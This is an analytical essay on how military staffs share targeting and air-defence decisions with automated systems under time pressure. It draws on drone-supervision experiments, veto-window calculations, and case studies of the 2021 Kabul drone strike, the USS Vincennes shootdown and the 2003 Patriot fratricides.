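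When there are too few people to review every contact, someone has to decide which ones they review. Taking contacts in order of arrival is simple, but an operator may spend 15 seconds on an obvious missile while an ambiguous aircraft waits. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) divides a fixed amount of human effort among cases, and an algorithm handles those that get none. An algorithm that does better than people on average may still do much worse than them on particular kinds of case, and a person's time is most valuable on those cases.

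*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) works out which cases a machine should refer to people when their performance worsens as their load increases. For each possible number of referrals, the machine calculates how much referring each case would reduce the expected loss, then adds up that many of the largest reductions. It refers the set of cases with the highest total and decides the rest itself. The method depends on the machine estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If it labels an airliner as a missile with high confidence, the airliner will rank low for referral and no officer will look at it.

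Reviewing a few contacts properly can also be better than reviewing all of them badly. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) considers an operator with a fixed time for a number of identical tasks. If each extra second on a task helps less than the one before, the operator should divide the time equally among all of them. Otherwise it can be best to give equal time to some tasks and none to the rest. Suppose a review catches 20 per cent of the machine's errors in ten seconds, 60 per cent in 15 and 70 per cent in 20. An officer with a minute for six contacts would catch twice as many errors by spending 15 seconds on each of four as by spending ten seconds on all six. Few officers would easily ignore two contacts on purpose, so that choice would probably have to be built into the system or standing orders.

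An officer can save more time by approving shots in groups. If six missiles come from the same direction at the same speed, the officer can approve all six shots in one decision. At 15 seconds per group, that is 2.5 seconds per target, and the queue disappears. This is reasonable if the contacts really are alike, because evidence about one is then evidence about the others. But an officer looking at the group as a whole may not notice a contact that doesn't belong, such as an airliner flying through the raid, so deciding which contacts to group matters as much as approving the shots.

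Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the U.S. Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that officers who cannot keep up will start grouping decisions, whether or not anyone planned for it. The machine then makes the lower-level decisions, and the person officially in the loop only supervises. They also expect officers to defer too readily to the machine or to change its settings without permission by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending the time allowed for others, hiding detail, or letting the machine handle more cases by itself. An officer who extends a response time to relieve pressure may disrupt the timing of other units that depend on the answer.

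Their essay offers an argument and a few quotations but no measurements. They quote two Israeli users of Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". The other spoke of 36,000 more targets waiting. At 20 seconds each, 36,000 reviews would take one person 200 hours. Lavender's own output created this queue. An attacker can let such targets wait or shorten the list, but a ship's crew under missile attack can do neither with the incoming missiles.

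### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Most of the experiments on operator capacity are about drones. Researchers estimate capacity with a quantity called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right again. A drone that flies by itself for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of five. Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that this assumes an operator who is always ready at the right moment. They added waiting time to the interaction time:

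fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone also waits a minute for attention, the fan-out falls from five to three. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that it needs help.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13, and had one of four kinds of support: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with a machine that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the support, with the smallest drop for the machine that fired by itself.

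Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed they were waiting, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the queue's share of all waiting rose from 5 to 11 per cent in the busier session. Operators with long unnoticed waits also scored much lower. The calculation with six contacts a minute is therefore a best case, because it assumes that the officer knows about every contact and always moves straight on to the next.

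Recommendations were the least helpful kind of support in the busy session. The display warned of future bottlenecks and suggested schedule changes, and operators spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked what the drones were doing. Advice takes time to consider, so a level of automation between manual and automatic control can give the operator more work than either.

The experiment is weaker evidence on mistaken attacks. In the quieter session, participants destroyed one target they had been told to leave alone, and in the busier session they destroyed seven, a statistically significant difference. Mitchell and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of support, although the report's summary says that the machine that fired by itself led to more such attacks. The text table also did badly. With three people per group and eight mistakes in all, the experiment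 was unlikely to settle the question.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the largest numbers of vehicles that operators had controlled effectively in earlier experiments. In every experiment, a machine kept the vehicles stable in flight. "Consent" here also includes machines that only suggest an action.

| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with no further aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
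| Drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Drones in two other experiments | Consent, in one also exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Consent | A short list of options, or consent | 5 |
| Flying munitions that search for targets | Automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

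The table often supports automating the flying more than automating the decision to attack. The highest number, 12, came from an experiment in which missiles navigated themselves while people still approved changes of target. That result also depends on how little the operator of a Tomahawk has to do, since the missile flies one way at high speed, leaving little time or fuel for anything beyond setting its goal. Performance dropped sharply when operators had 16 missiles to manage.

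Capacity also depends on how strictly performance is judged. In a later calculation for the combat drones that counted missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four, and results got much worse beyond about five. In most of the other studies, expert observers judged whether control was good enough. All were simulations, nearly all with a single type of vehicle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards from the published descriptions.

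Experimental results on consent and exception also conflict. In one experiment with up to four drones, operators performed better and understood the situation better under management by consent than under management by exception. In another, operators grew so used to correct proposals that they approved attacks on things that were not targets. Consent is a poor safeguard if people approve by habit, but removing the approval step would not necessarily make those attacks less common.

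These numbers don't measure how many missiles an air defence officer can handle. A drone can usually circle until the operator is free, using some extra fuel and perhaps delaying an attack, whereas an officer must respond to an incoming missile before it arrives. The useful measure for defence is how many contacts per minute an officer can review in time with an acceptable error rate, which the drone experiments did not measure.

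## Low time pressure: people decide every step

When a staff has more time than it needs and few targets, people can make every decision in the kill chain. In a planned strike on a building, intelligence analysts decide where to point the sensors and interpret the pictures. One analyst proposes the building as a target and another checks the evidence. Other specialists estimate how many civilians are inside or nearby and find out where friendly troops are. A weapons planner chooses the bomb, its fuse and the direction of attack, a military lawyer advises, and a commander approves or refuses. After the aircrew has dropped the bomb, analysts study new pictures to see what it hit.

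Machines still do much of the work. Autopilots keep drones over the target, software estimates how far a blast will reach, databases list nearby schools and hospitals, and the bomb steers itself. Such a chain may be close to level 10 for acquiring information and carrying out the attack, but between levels 1 and 4 for deciding. Only the decisions are manual, and people still base them on what machines record and display.

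### What extra time can buy

An extra hour can give a second drone time to arrive and look into a courtyard that a wall hides from the first. It can also give a second analyst time to check the identification. If two analysts each miss one mistaken identification in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Much of that benefit disappears if the second analyst already knows what the first concluded.

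A lawyer with time to read the evidence can ask for more of it. A ship's crew can call an unknown aircraft by radio, and an attacker can sometimes warn the people in a building, though the warning also lets fighters escape. Waiting may be enough, since an aircraft that turns away probably does not intend to attack.

How much any of this helps depends on whether the new evidence would look different if the target were harmless:

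odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if hostile ÷ chance if harmless)

Suppose the odds that a driver is a bomber are 1 to 32, and watchers see him load heavy containers into his car. If harmless drivers do this as often as bombers, it isn't evidence either way, and the odds stay at 1 to 32 even after five sightings. But if the watchers wrongly believe that bombers do it twice as often, five sightings over a day will raise their estimate to even odds.

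### What manual control costs

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did no better in the hour after that. The task was duller than most military work, but a real operator may wait far longer for a signal.

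Mackworth's volunteers kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This schedule doubles the staff, so watching one screen around the clock takes six people a day on eight-hour shifts, or between eight and nine in total if each works five days a week. Just watching six drone feeds would take about 50 people. A force without that many people has to accept longer watches, more fatigue and more missed detections.

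Slow early steps can also use up the time for later ones. If a target will stay in place for six hours and identifying it takes five and a half, the civilian check, the choice of weapon, the legal advice and the approval have to fit into the remaining 30 minutes. The staff can choose a weapon early, but they can't rely on an early count of civilians, because a street that is empty at noon may be crowded at 5 p.m. They therefore have to reserve time for that count near the end.

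### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, including seven children. US forces were evacuating people from the city's airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. These figures come from the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the public summary of a classified review by Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general.

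Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the previous 36 hours, his forces had received more than 60 intelligence reports, some of them conflicting, about imminent threats. The reports repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound linked to the group when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. Its occupants collected a bag, and the drones followed the car for the next eight hours.

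The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation that the ACLU represents. He drove twice to a compound that contained the organisation's office and stayed for an hour and 47 minutes each time. The men unloaded bags and jugs on the first visit, and on the second they loaded items that the watchers took for explosives. The car therefore spent more than three and a half hours at a place where there was an innocent explanation for the cargo, but McKenzie said only that "we now know" the office was there.

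Knowing who used that building would have helped to distinguish an aid worker from a bomber in a way that watching men carry containers could not, because both might carry them. To make matters worse, at about the time the car left the office in the morning, US forces happened to receive intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. In his review, Said blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief), together with execution errors and communication failures. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown".

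The team had spent all day trying to establish who was in the car, but had about two minutes to check for civilians around it. The car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. McKenzie said the team fired then because the car was stationary, and to reduce the risk to civilians. According to CBS News, Said found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, and that nobody had noticed.

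In the assessment after the strike, the team reported a second explosion, which appeared to confirm the mistaken belief that the car was carrying a bomb. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause. McKenzie acknowledged the error 19 days after the strike.

He insisted that the strike was "not a rushed strike", but he also spoke of "extreme time pressure" and said there had been no time to establish a pattern of life, the routine of the people at a place. Both descriptions can be right, because eight hours is ample time to follow a car but very little to learn a man's habits, which may take weeks. The Kabul strike therefore doesn't show what people do with unlimited time, though it does count against the assumption that each extra hour of watching makes a mistake less likely.

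Said told reporters that he had "the luxury of time" to spend weeks on data that the strike team had to judge in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also knew how the strike had ended and had not chosen the target, so time alone can't explain why he saw what the team missed.

Said advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from one carried out in such unusual conditions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that the case raises doubts about the programme's basic methods. The critics have the better argument on confirmation bias, because analysts can misread a man with a jug in any city, however much time they have. Said himself recommended procedures to counter that bias and a review of how staffs check for civilians before a strike.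 One such procedure would be to assign an analyst to argue that the target is harmless, with time to look for evidence.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had far less time in 1988, but people also made the decisions that led the ship to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's computers recorded the radar data and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the system's data with what the crew believed. The table is based on Rear Admiral Fogarty's report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in GMT.

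| Time | Distance | Recorded height | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 270 m | Labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" after take-off |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 1,880 m | An operator reports the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 52 km | about 2,100 m | The ship announces that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 37 km | about 3,000 m | The captain holds fire |
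| 06:53 | 30 km | 3,420 m | Late in this minute, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 21 km | about 3,800 m | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 4,100 m | The first missile hits |

The false identification came from a device that prompts aircraft to transmit an identifying code. The airliner, Flight 655, sent only code 6760, in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. But the operator left the device aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main combat system never recorded a military code for Flight 655. After someone said "F-14", several people in the control room treated the identification as settled.

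The mistake about height is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so an officer had to read it as a number on a smaller display. One operator repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The captain's main air defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking. As the aircraft closed from 30 to 22 km away, its recorded height rose by about 350 m in less than 40 seconds, so anyone who had watched the number for ten seconds would have seen it climb by about 90 m.

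Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the data fit that expectation. Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused range with altitude, or might have read out only the falling range, which his listeners took for altitude. Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet (about 2,400 m), which was the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

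Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Gen. George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. All three judged that the captain had acted reasonably given what he was told. They were reviewing their own service or command, but their disagreement about the cause makes their findings more credible than if they had all given the same account.

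Warnings did little to resolve the doubt. The *Vincennes* issued eight on two emergency frequencies, and the nearby frigate USS *Sides* issued a ninth. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civil emergency frequency. He also found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. An airliner's crew might well have stayed silent, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack, but the captain counted it among his reasons for firing.

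Some of the human judgement was good. The captain of the *Vincennes* waited more than a minute after the aircraft had passed the distance at which he had said he would fire. When one officer stood up and suggested that it might be an airliner, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the *Sides*, the captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew took it for an airliner. His judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. The *Vincennes* also had a jammed gun, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor of its control room.

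Organisation also played a part. The captain had made his best air defence officer an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer to coordinate the ship's air defence. Crist thought this removed a double check on the operators' reports. A 1992 thesis, held in the Black Vault archive of declassified documents, also examines organisation and context, whereas other studies had concentrated on stress.

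The crew also had trouble operating the equipment. One operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. The missiles launched 17 seconds after the captain turned the key. The delay made no difference against an airliner, but it is longer than the 15 seconds available to decide in the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile.

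The errors persisted after the engagement, when Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor. The Pentagon then promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A better display would have addressed the altitude error directly, but psychological testing is a less certain remedy because several people accepted the same false report.

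### When to keep the decisions manual

Manual control is the better choice when a mistaken attack would have grave consequences, the evidence is ambiguous and the force can wait. The force must also be able to use the time well, for example by finding out who owns a building or sending a second sensor. It needs enough rested people to keep watching, including someone outside the original team to check the team's conclusions. People may not use the extra time even when they have it. The Lavender reviewer quoted earlier spent 20 seconds on each target, although the targets could wait.

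Both cases suggest signs that manual control is starting to fail. People repeat a conclusion ("it's an F-14") and stop giving the reading behind it. Every new observation seems to confirm that conclusion, even those that would fit a harmless target just as well. The commander is busy with another fight and relies on a single adviser, or operators raise their voices and keep pressing the same button.

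A staff can also measure the danger by calculating the time-pressure ratio for the remaining steps and recalculating it whenever the target moves. When the car stopped in the courtyard in Kabul, the team needed to restart its check for civilians, however long the drones had been overhead. If a proper check needs ten minutes and the team expects the car to leave in five, the ratio is 2. The commander then has to find more time, let the car go and keep following it, or accept an incomplete check.

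## Moderate time pressure: people and machines share the steps

Under moderate time pressure, people don't have time to perform the whole kill chain, but they can still make one or two of its judgements properly. The force has to choose which judgements people make and how much of each to leave to the machine. In the moderate simulation by Jones and colleagues, for example, people had time to veto the riskiest steps but not to approve them.

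### Three ways to share a decision

A machine can gather and sort the data while a person decides what to do. The two can also share the decision through management by consent or management by exception. The table gives invented times for a ship's air defence officer dealing with one contact.

| Arrangement | What the officer does | Time | What the officer has to know | If the officer does nothing |
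|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine sorts, officer decides | Reads the sorted picture (8 s), checks the contact's identity (5 s), compares weapons (10 s), gives the order (2 s) | 25 s | The situation, the rules of engagement and what each weapon can do | No shot |
| Machine recommends, officer approves | Reads the proposal (2 s), checks the identity (5 s), presses a button (1 s) | 8 s | Enough about the contact to notice a wrong proposal | No shot |
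| Machine acts unless stopped | Reads the announcement (2 s), checks the identity (5 s), presses a button if it is wrong (1 s) | 8 s | The same, and how long the countdown has left | The system fires |

Approving and vetoing both take eight seconds because the officer has to make the same check. Management by exception therefore saves time only by letting the shot go ahead before the officer has finished checking.

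An officer can cut the time from eight seconds to three by skipping the identity check. If the log records only the approval, a reviewer can't tell this from a careful decision.

Giving an officer the knowledge to check a machine's conclusion can be harder than giving them the time. An officer who has followed a contact for several minutes may know that it took off from a civil airport, whereas one who first looks at it when the countdown starts has to find that out. The officer also needs evidence other than the machine's conclusion. If the console shows only the label "missile", the officer can't use it to check whether the label is correct.

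Leaving the whole decision to the officer avoids some of these problems, but the machine's sorting still influences which contacts the officer considers. If the machine ranks thirty contacts by danger and the officer has time for only the top five, no one reviews the other twenty-five.

### How long a veto window has to be

Some of the officer's responses will take much longer than eight seconds. A lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow, is a common way to describe this. Suppose the median is 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the times is 0.5. The share of intended vetoes that arrive in time is then:

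share in time = Φ(ln(window ÷ 8) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. About 17 per cent of intended vetoes arrive in time with a 5-second window, 50 per cent with an 8-second window and 90 per cent with a 15-second window.

The same times apply to approvals, but a late approval has the opposite effect. Suppose the machine proposes 100 shots, 95 at missiles and five at friendly aircraft, and the officer always decides correctly but sometimes too late.

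| Time allowed | Responses in time | With a veto: shots at friendly aircraft | With approval: missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 17% | 4.1 | 79 |
| 8 s | 50% | 2.5 | 48 |
| 15 s | 90% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 25 s | 99% | 0.1 | 1 |

With five seconds, the officer has little influence under either arrangement. With 25 seconds, the two arrangements give almost the same results, so the force could require approval and lose little.

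These figures hold only if the officer is watching when the countdown starts and recognises every mistake. If the officer spends the first five seconds of a 15-second window looking at another screen, the share of vetoes made in time falls from 90 to 67 per cent. An officer who watches from the start but recognises only 60 per cent of mistakes would stop 54 per cent of all mistakes with a 15-second window, and no more than 60 per cent with unlimited time.

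The window also has to fit within the time available. In the earlier example of two sea-skimming missiles, the crew had 65 seconds to decide about the slower one and 15 about the faster one. A 15-second window would take up all the time for the faster missile, so the countdown would have to start as soon as the radar confirmed the track. Against the slower missile, the system could gather evidence for 40 seconds and still give the officer 25 seconds. It could also prepare the launcher during the countdown to keep the delay before the shot as short as possible.

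A machine's pace can change how people work as well as which of its actions they can stop. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues had 36 volunteers play a tablet game in which a new spaceship appeared every two seconds and the player had to draw its route to a planet. Players needed an average of 2.6 seconds per ship, so they could not keep up alone. In some games, a software agent drew a straight line for any ship that had gone two seconds without a route.

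Players mostly let the agent draw the routes and then corrected its work. The average number of first routes they drew fell from 126 per game to 23, while the number they redrew rose to 44, compared with 22 when they played alone. The researchers had expected players to keep drawing most of the routes and leave only the excess to the agent. The average score rose by 39 per cent.

The researchers then simulated other delays. With delays of 5.6 to 11.6 seconds, the simulated player drew 50 to 95 per cent of the first routes, but the score was lower. No volunteers played with these delays, so the researchers had to assume how reliance on the agent would change with its speed. The experiment with volunteers shows only that people readily became supervisors when a machine worked slightly faster than they did. Supervision worked well because players could redraw the agent's bad routes, whereas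 a mistake with a missile can rarely be corrected afterwards.

### Experiments with pilots and drone operators

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested whether pilots do better when they keep control of the weapon. Twelve pilots, averaging 1,183 flying hours, sat in a simulator built from an Agwagon crop-dusting aeroplane. They had to follow a flight path, correct any abnormal lights and gauges, and attack ground targets that appeared about once a minute. The pilots always did the flying and monitoring themselves, so only the targeting varied.

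Each pilot flew three four-minute trials with manual targeting and two six-minute trials with automation. In the partly automated trial, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the fully automated trial, the computer also released the weapon. The pilot had to watch and later say how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. Half the pilots flew the partly automated trial first. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

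| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the flight path | Full automation | Partial automation | Manual |
| Responding to lights and gauges | Partial automation, 3.28 s | No clear difference between manual and either form of automation | Full automation, 3.81 s |

The ranking for flight-path accuracy comes from Hancock's description and graph. The averages in his text, an error of 1.19 for manual trials and 1.37 for automated ones, suggest the opposite ranking, so he or the publisher probably swapped them.

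Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. His results support this only weakly, because pilots flew more accurately when the computer did all the targeting, and they considered flying their most important task. Both differences between full and partial automation only just reached statistical significance (t was about 2.25 and 2.28, and the threshold with 12 pilots is 2.20). The half-second delay under full automation may also have occurred because pilots had to count the computer's hits, which they did not have to do in the partly automated trial.

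The targeting results can't settle the matter either, because pilots made so few mistakes in every condition that there was little room for one condition to do better than another. In the fully automated trials, only one pilot failed to report the computer's error correctly. With one target a minute and trials of a few minutes, pilots had time to check each target. They had no way to stop a shot under full automation, so the experiment didn't test a veto.

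In the four-drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, three of the 12 participants used the version in which the machine armed and fired weapons by itself after up to 30 seconds' warning. They correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The researchers took this as evidence that the participants understood the situation and weren't just clicking on warnings. Counting only veto button presses can therefore underestimate how often people intervene.

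The veto group had fewer actions to perform. Observers rated its members' grasp of the current situation highest, but they were no better than the others at anticipating what would happen next. They also answered text messages about as slowly as the group with only a text table, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Monitoring a machine in order to veto its actions may therefore be about as demanding as doing the work by hand.

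Each participant nominally had two chances to attack a cancelled target in the quieter session and three in the busier one. With 12 people, the eight mistaken attacks were about 4 per cent of the chances in the quieter session and 19 per cent in the busier one. Mitchell and colleagues suspected automation bias in the veto group, because its members willingly changed the drones' routes but seemed reluctant to interfere with firing, which they regarded as the machine's job. But the group with only the text table destroyed more wrong targets than any other group, even though it had no machine to trust, so overload may cause the same mistake.

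### Good days and bad days

Hancock's pilots and the drone operators mostly worked with machines that functioned properly. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on how more automation affects performance when the machine works and when it fails. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people became less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed and they had to take over.

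The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This favours having the machine sort the contacts and the officer choose what to do, if there is time. An officer who has to choose must keep following the situation, and so has less to catch up on if the machine breaks down.

How much this matters depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a highly automated defence succeeds in 95 per cent of engagements when its machine works and 30 per cent when it fails, while a moderately automated one succeeds in 90 and 60 per cent. With f as the share of engagements in which the machine fails, they do equally well when:

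95 − 65f = 90 − 30f, so f = 1/7

The highly automated defence performs better on average if its machine fails in fewer than one in seven engagements. However, the failures may happen in succession, for example when an enemy finds a way to confuse the software. A crew would then have a 30 per cent chance of success in each engagement throughout a raid.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who examined the evidence from complex work settings, question whether the method of the meta-analysis can support such conclusions. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the levels of automation within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. In an experiment with two levels and a significant difference between them, tau can only be −1 or +1, so a small improvement counts as much as a large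 one. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size, and it can't supply the percentages needed for the calculation above.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Accepting a machine's proposals is often sensible, although this automation bias can look like laziness. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposals are right, and a hurried officer who checks them all catches three of the five wrong ones but also rejects a tenth of the right ones, or 9.5. Checking then raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 11.5.

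The check is still worthwhile if a wrong shot is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a missed one (9.5 ÷ 3). In a crowded sky with few attackers, shooting down a friendly aircraft may easily be that much worse. But the officer seldom gets feedback showing that the check is worthwhile. The machine is right 19 times out of 20, and every unnecessary rejection makes the officer look timid, so over weeks the officer learns to agree with the machine.

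Training can make this worse. If every contact in an exercise is a real missile, officers score best by agreeing with the machine at once. A force could include false contacts in exercises and penalise firing at one as heavily as failing to fire at a real missile, so that officers practise disagreeing. More accurate machines don't remove the problem, because they give people less practice at finding errors.

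### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, so two of the eleven targets were friendly. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

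According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot's computers classify each contact and show the result as an icon on a screen in the crew's control station. The system can also send a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An operator authorises each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. Mitchell and colleagues note that crews often used such highly automated modes.

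The British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent the identification signal, received no answer and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

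The crew had a minute, far longer than the 8-second response in the earlier example, but they could check very little in that time. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed without the pilots noticing. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, although Iraq had only some of them. The icon and the silence both suggested a missile, and another minute with the same screen would probably not have changed the crew's minds, though a data link showing friendly aircraft on their way home might have.

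A Patriot battery shot down the American aircraft, a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lt. Nathan White, on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without intending to fire yet. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

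The officers could have stopped the shot if they had remembered which mode the system was in and understood what their order would do. They thought the order would give them time to decide, but it removed the last obstacle to firing. A longer veto window would have helped only if someone had realised that the countdown had begun. The clearest remedy is a display that shows what the system will do next, and a "ready" command that never fires a missile without a separate order.

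The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. It found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Over that many sorties, a system that mistakenly fires on one in 20,500 would shoot at two friendly aircraft. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate classifier can produce an unacceptable share of wrong shots.

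The board also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that the force could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. According to SpaceNews's summary of the findings, the Patriot had too much autonomy and troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

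That diagnosis fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, and more authority would not have helped them identify the aircraft. They needed the board's other remedies, better identification and shared data, at least as much. Switching every Patriot to semi-automatic mode would also have left crews with less time against real ballistic missiles.

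Training had also contributed. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing reported that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track all friendly and enemy aircraft around them had weakened. Without those skills, an officer who can veto a shot has little basis for deciding when to do so.

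The dangers were well known beforehand. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why it had never received enough support for a lasting fix. Identification equipment has to work across every service and allied force, so an air defence unit can't repair it alone. Telling crews to be more careful is much cheaper, but it would not have restored the Tornado's missing signal.

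### How much an approval contributes

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say, yet the computer had largely settled the decision by classifying the aircraft as a missile. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes in such cases. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has 0. The person's share of responsibility is:

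responsibility = uncertainty about the action once the machine's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the action beforehand

The officer's share ranges from 0, when the officer always follows the machine and its output exactly predicts what will happen, to 100 per cent, when the officer's choices have no connection with the output.

Suppose a machine labels half of all contacts as hostile, and the officer overrules hostile and non-hostile labels at the same rate. If the officer overrules 1 per cent of labels, the officer's share is 8 per cent. It rises to 29 per cent when the officer overrules 5 per cent of labels, and to 72 per cent when the officer overrules 20 per cent. The share rises quickly at first because even occasional disagreement makes the action much harder to predict from the label.

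The formula measures the officer's influence but not its quality. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. An officer who carefully checked every contact would score 0 if both the officer and the machine identified them all correctly. The score therefore doesn't prove that an officer is careless or useful. "Responsibility" here means only causal influence, so the score also doesn't establish whether the officer deserves blame.

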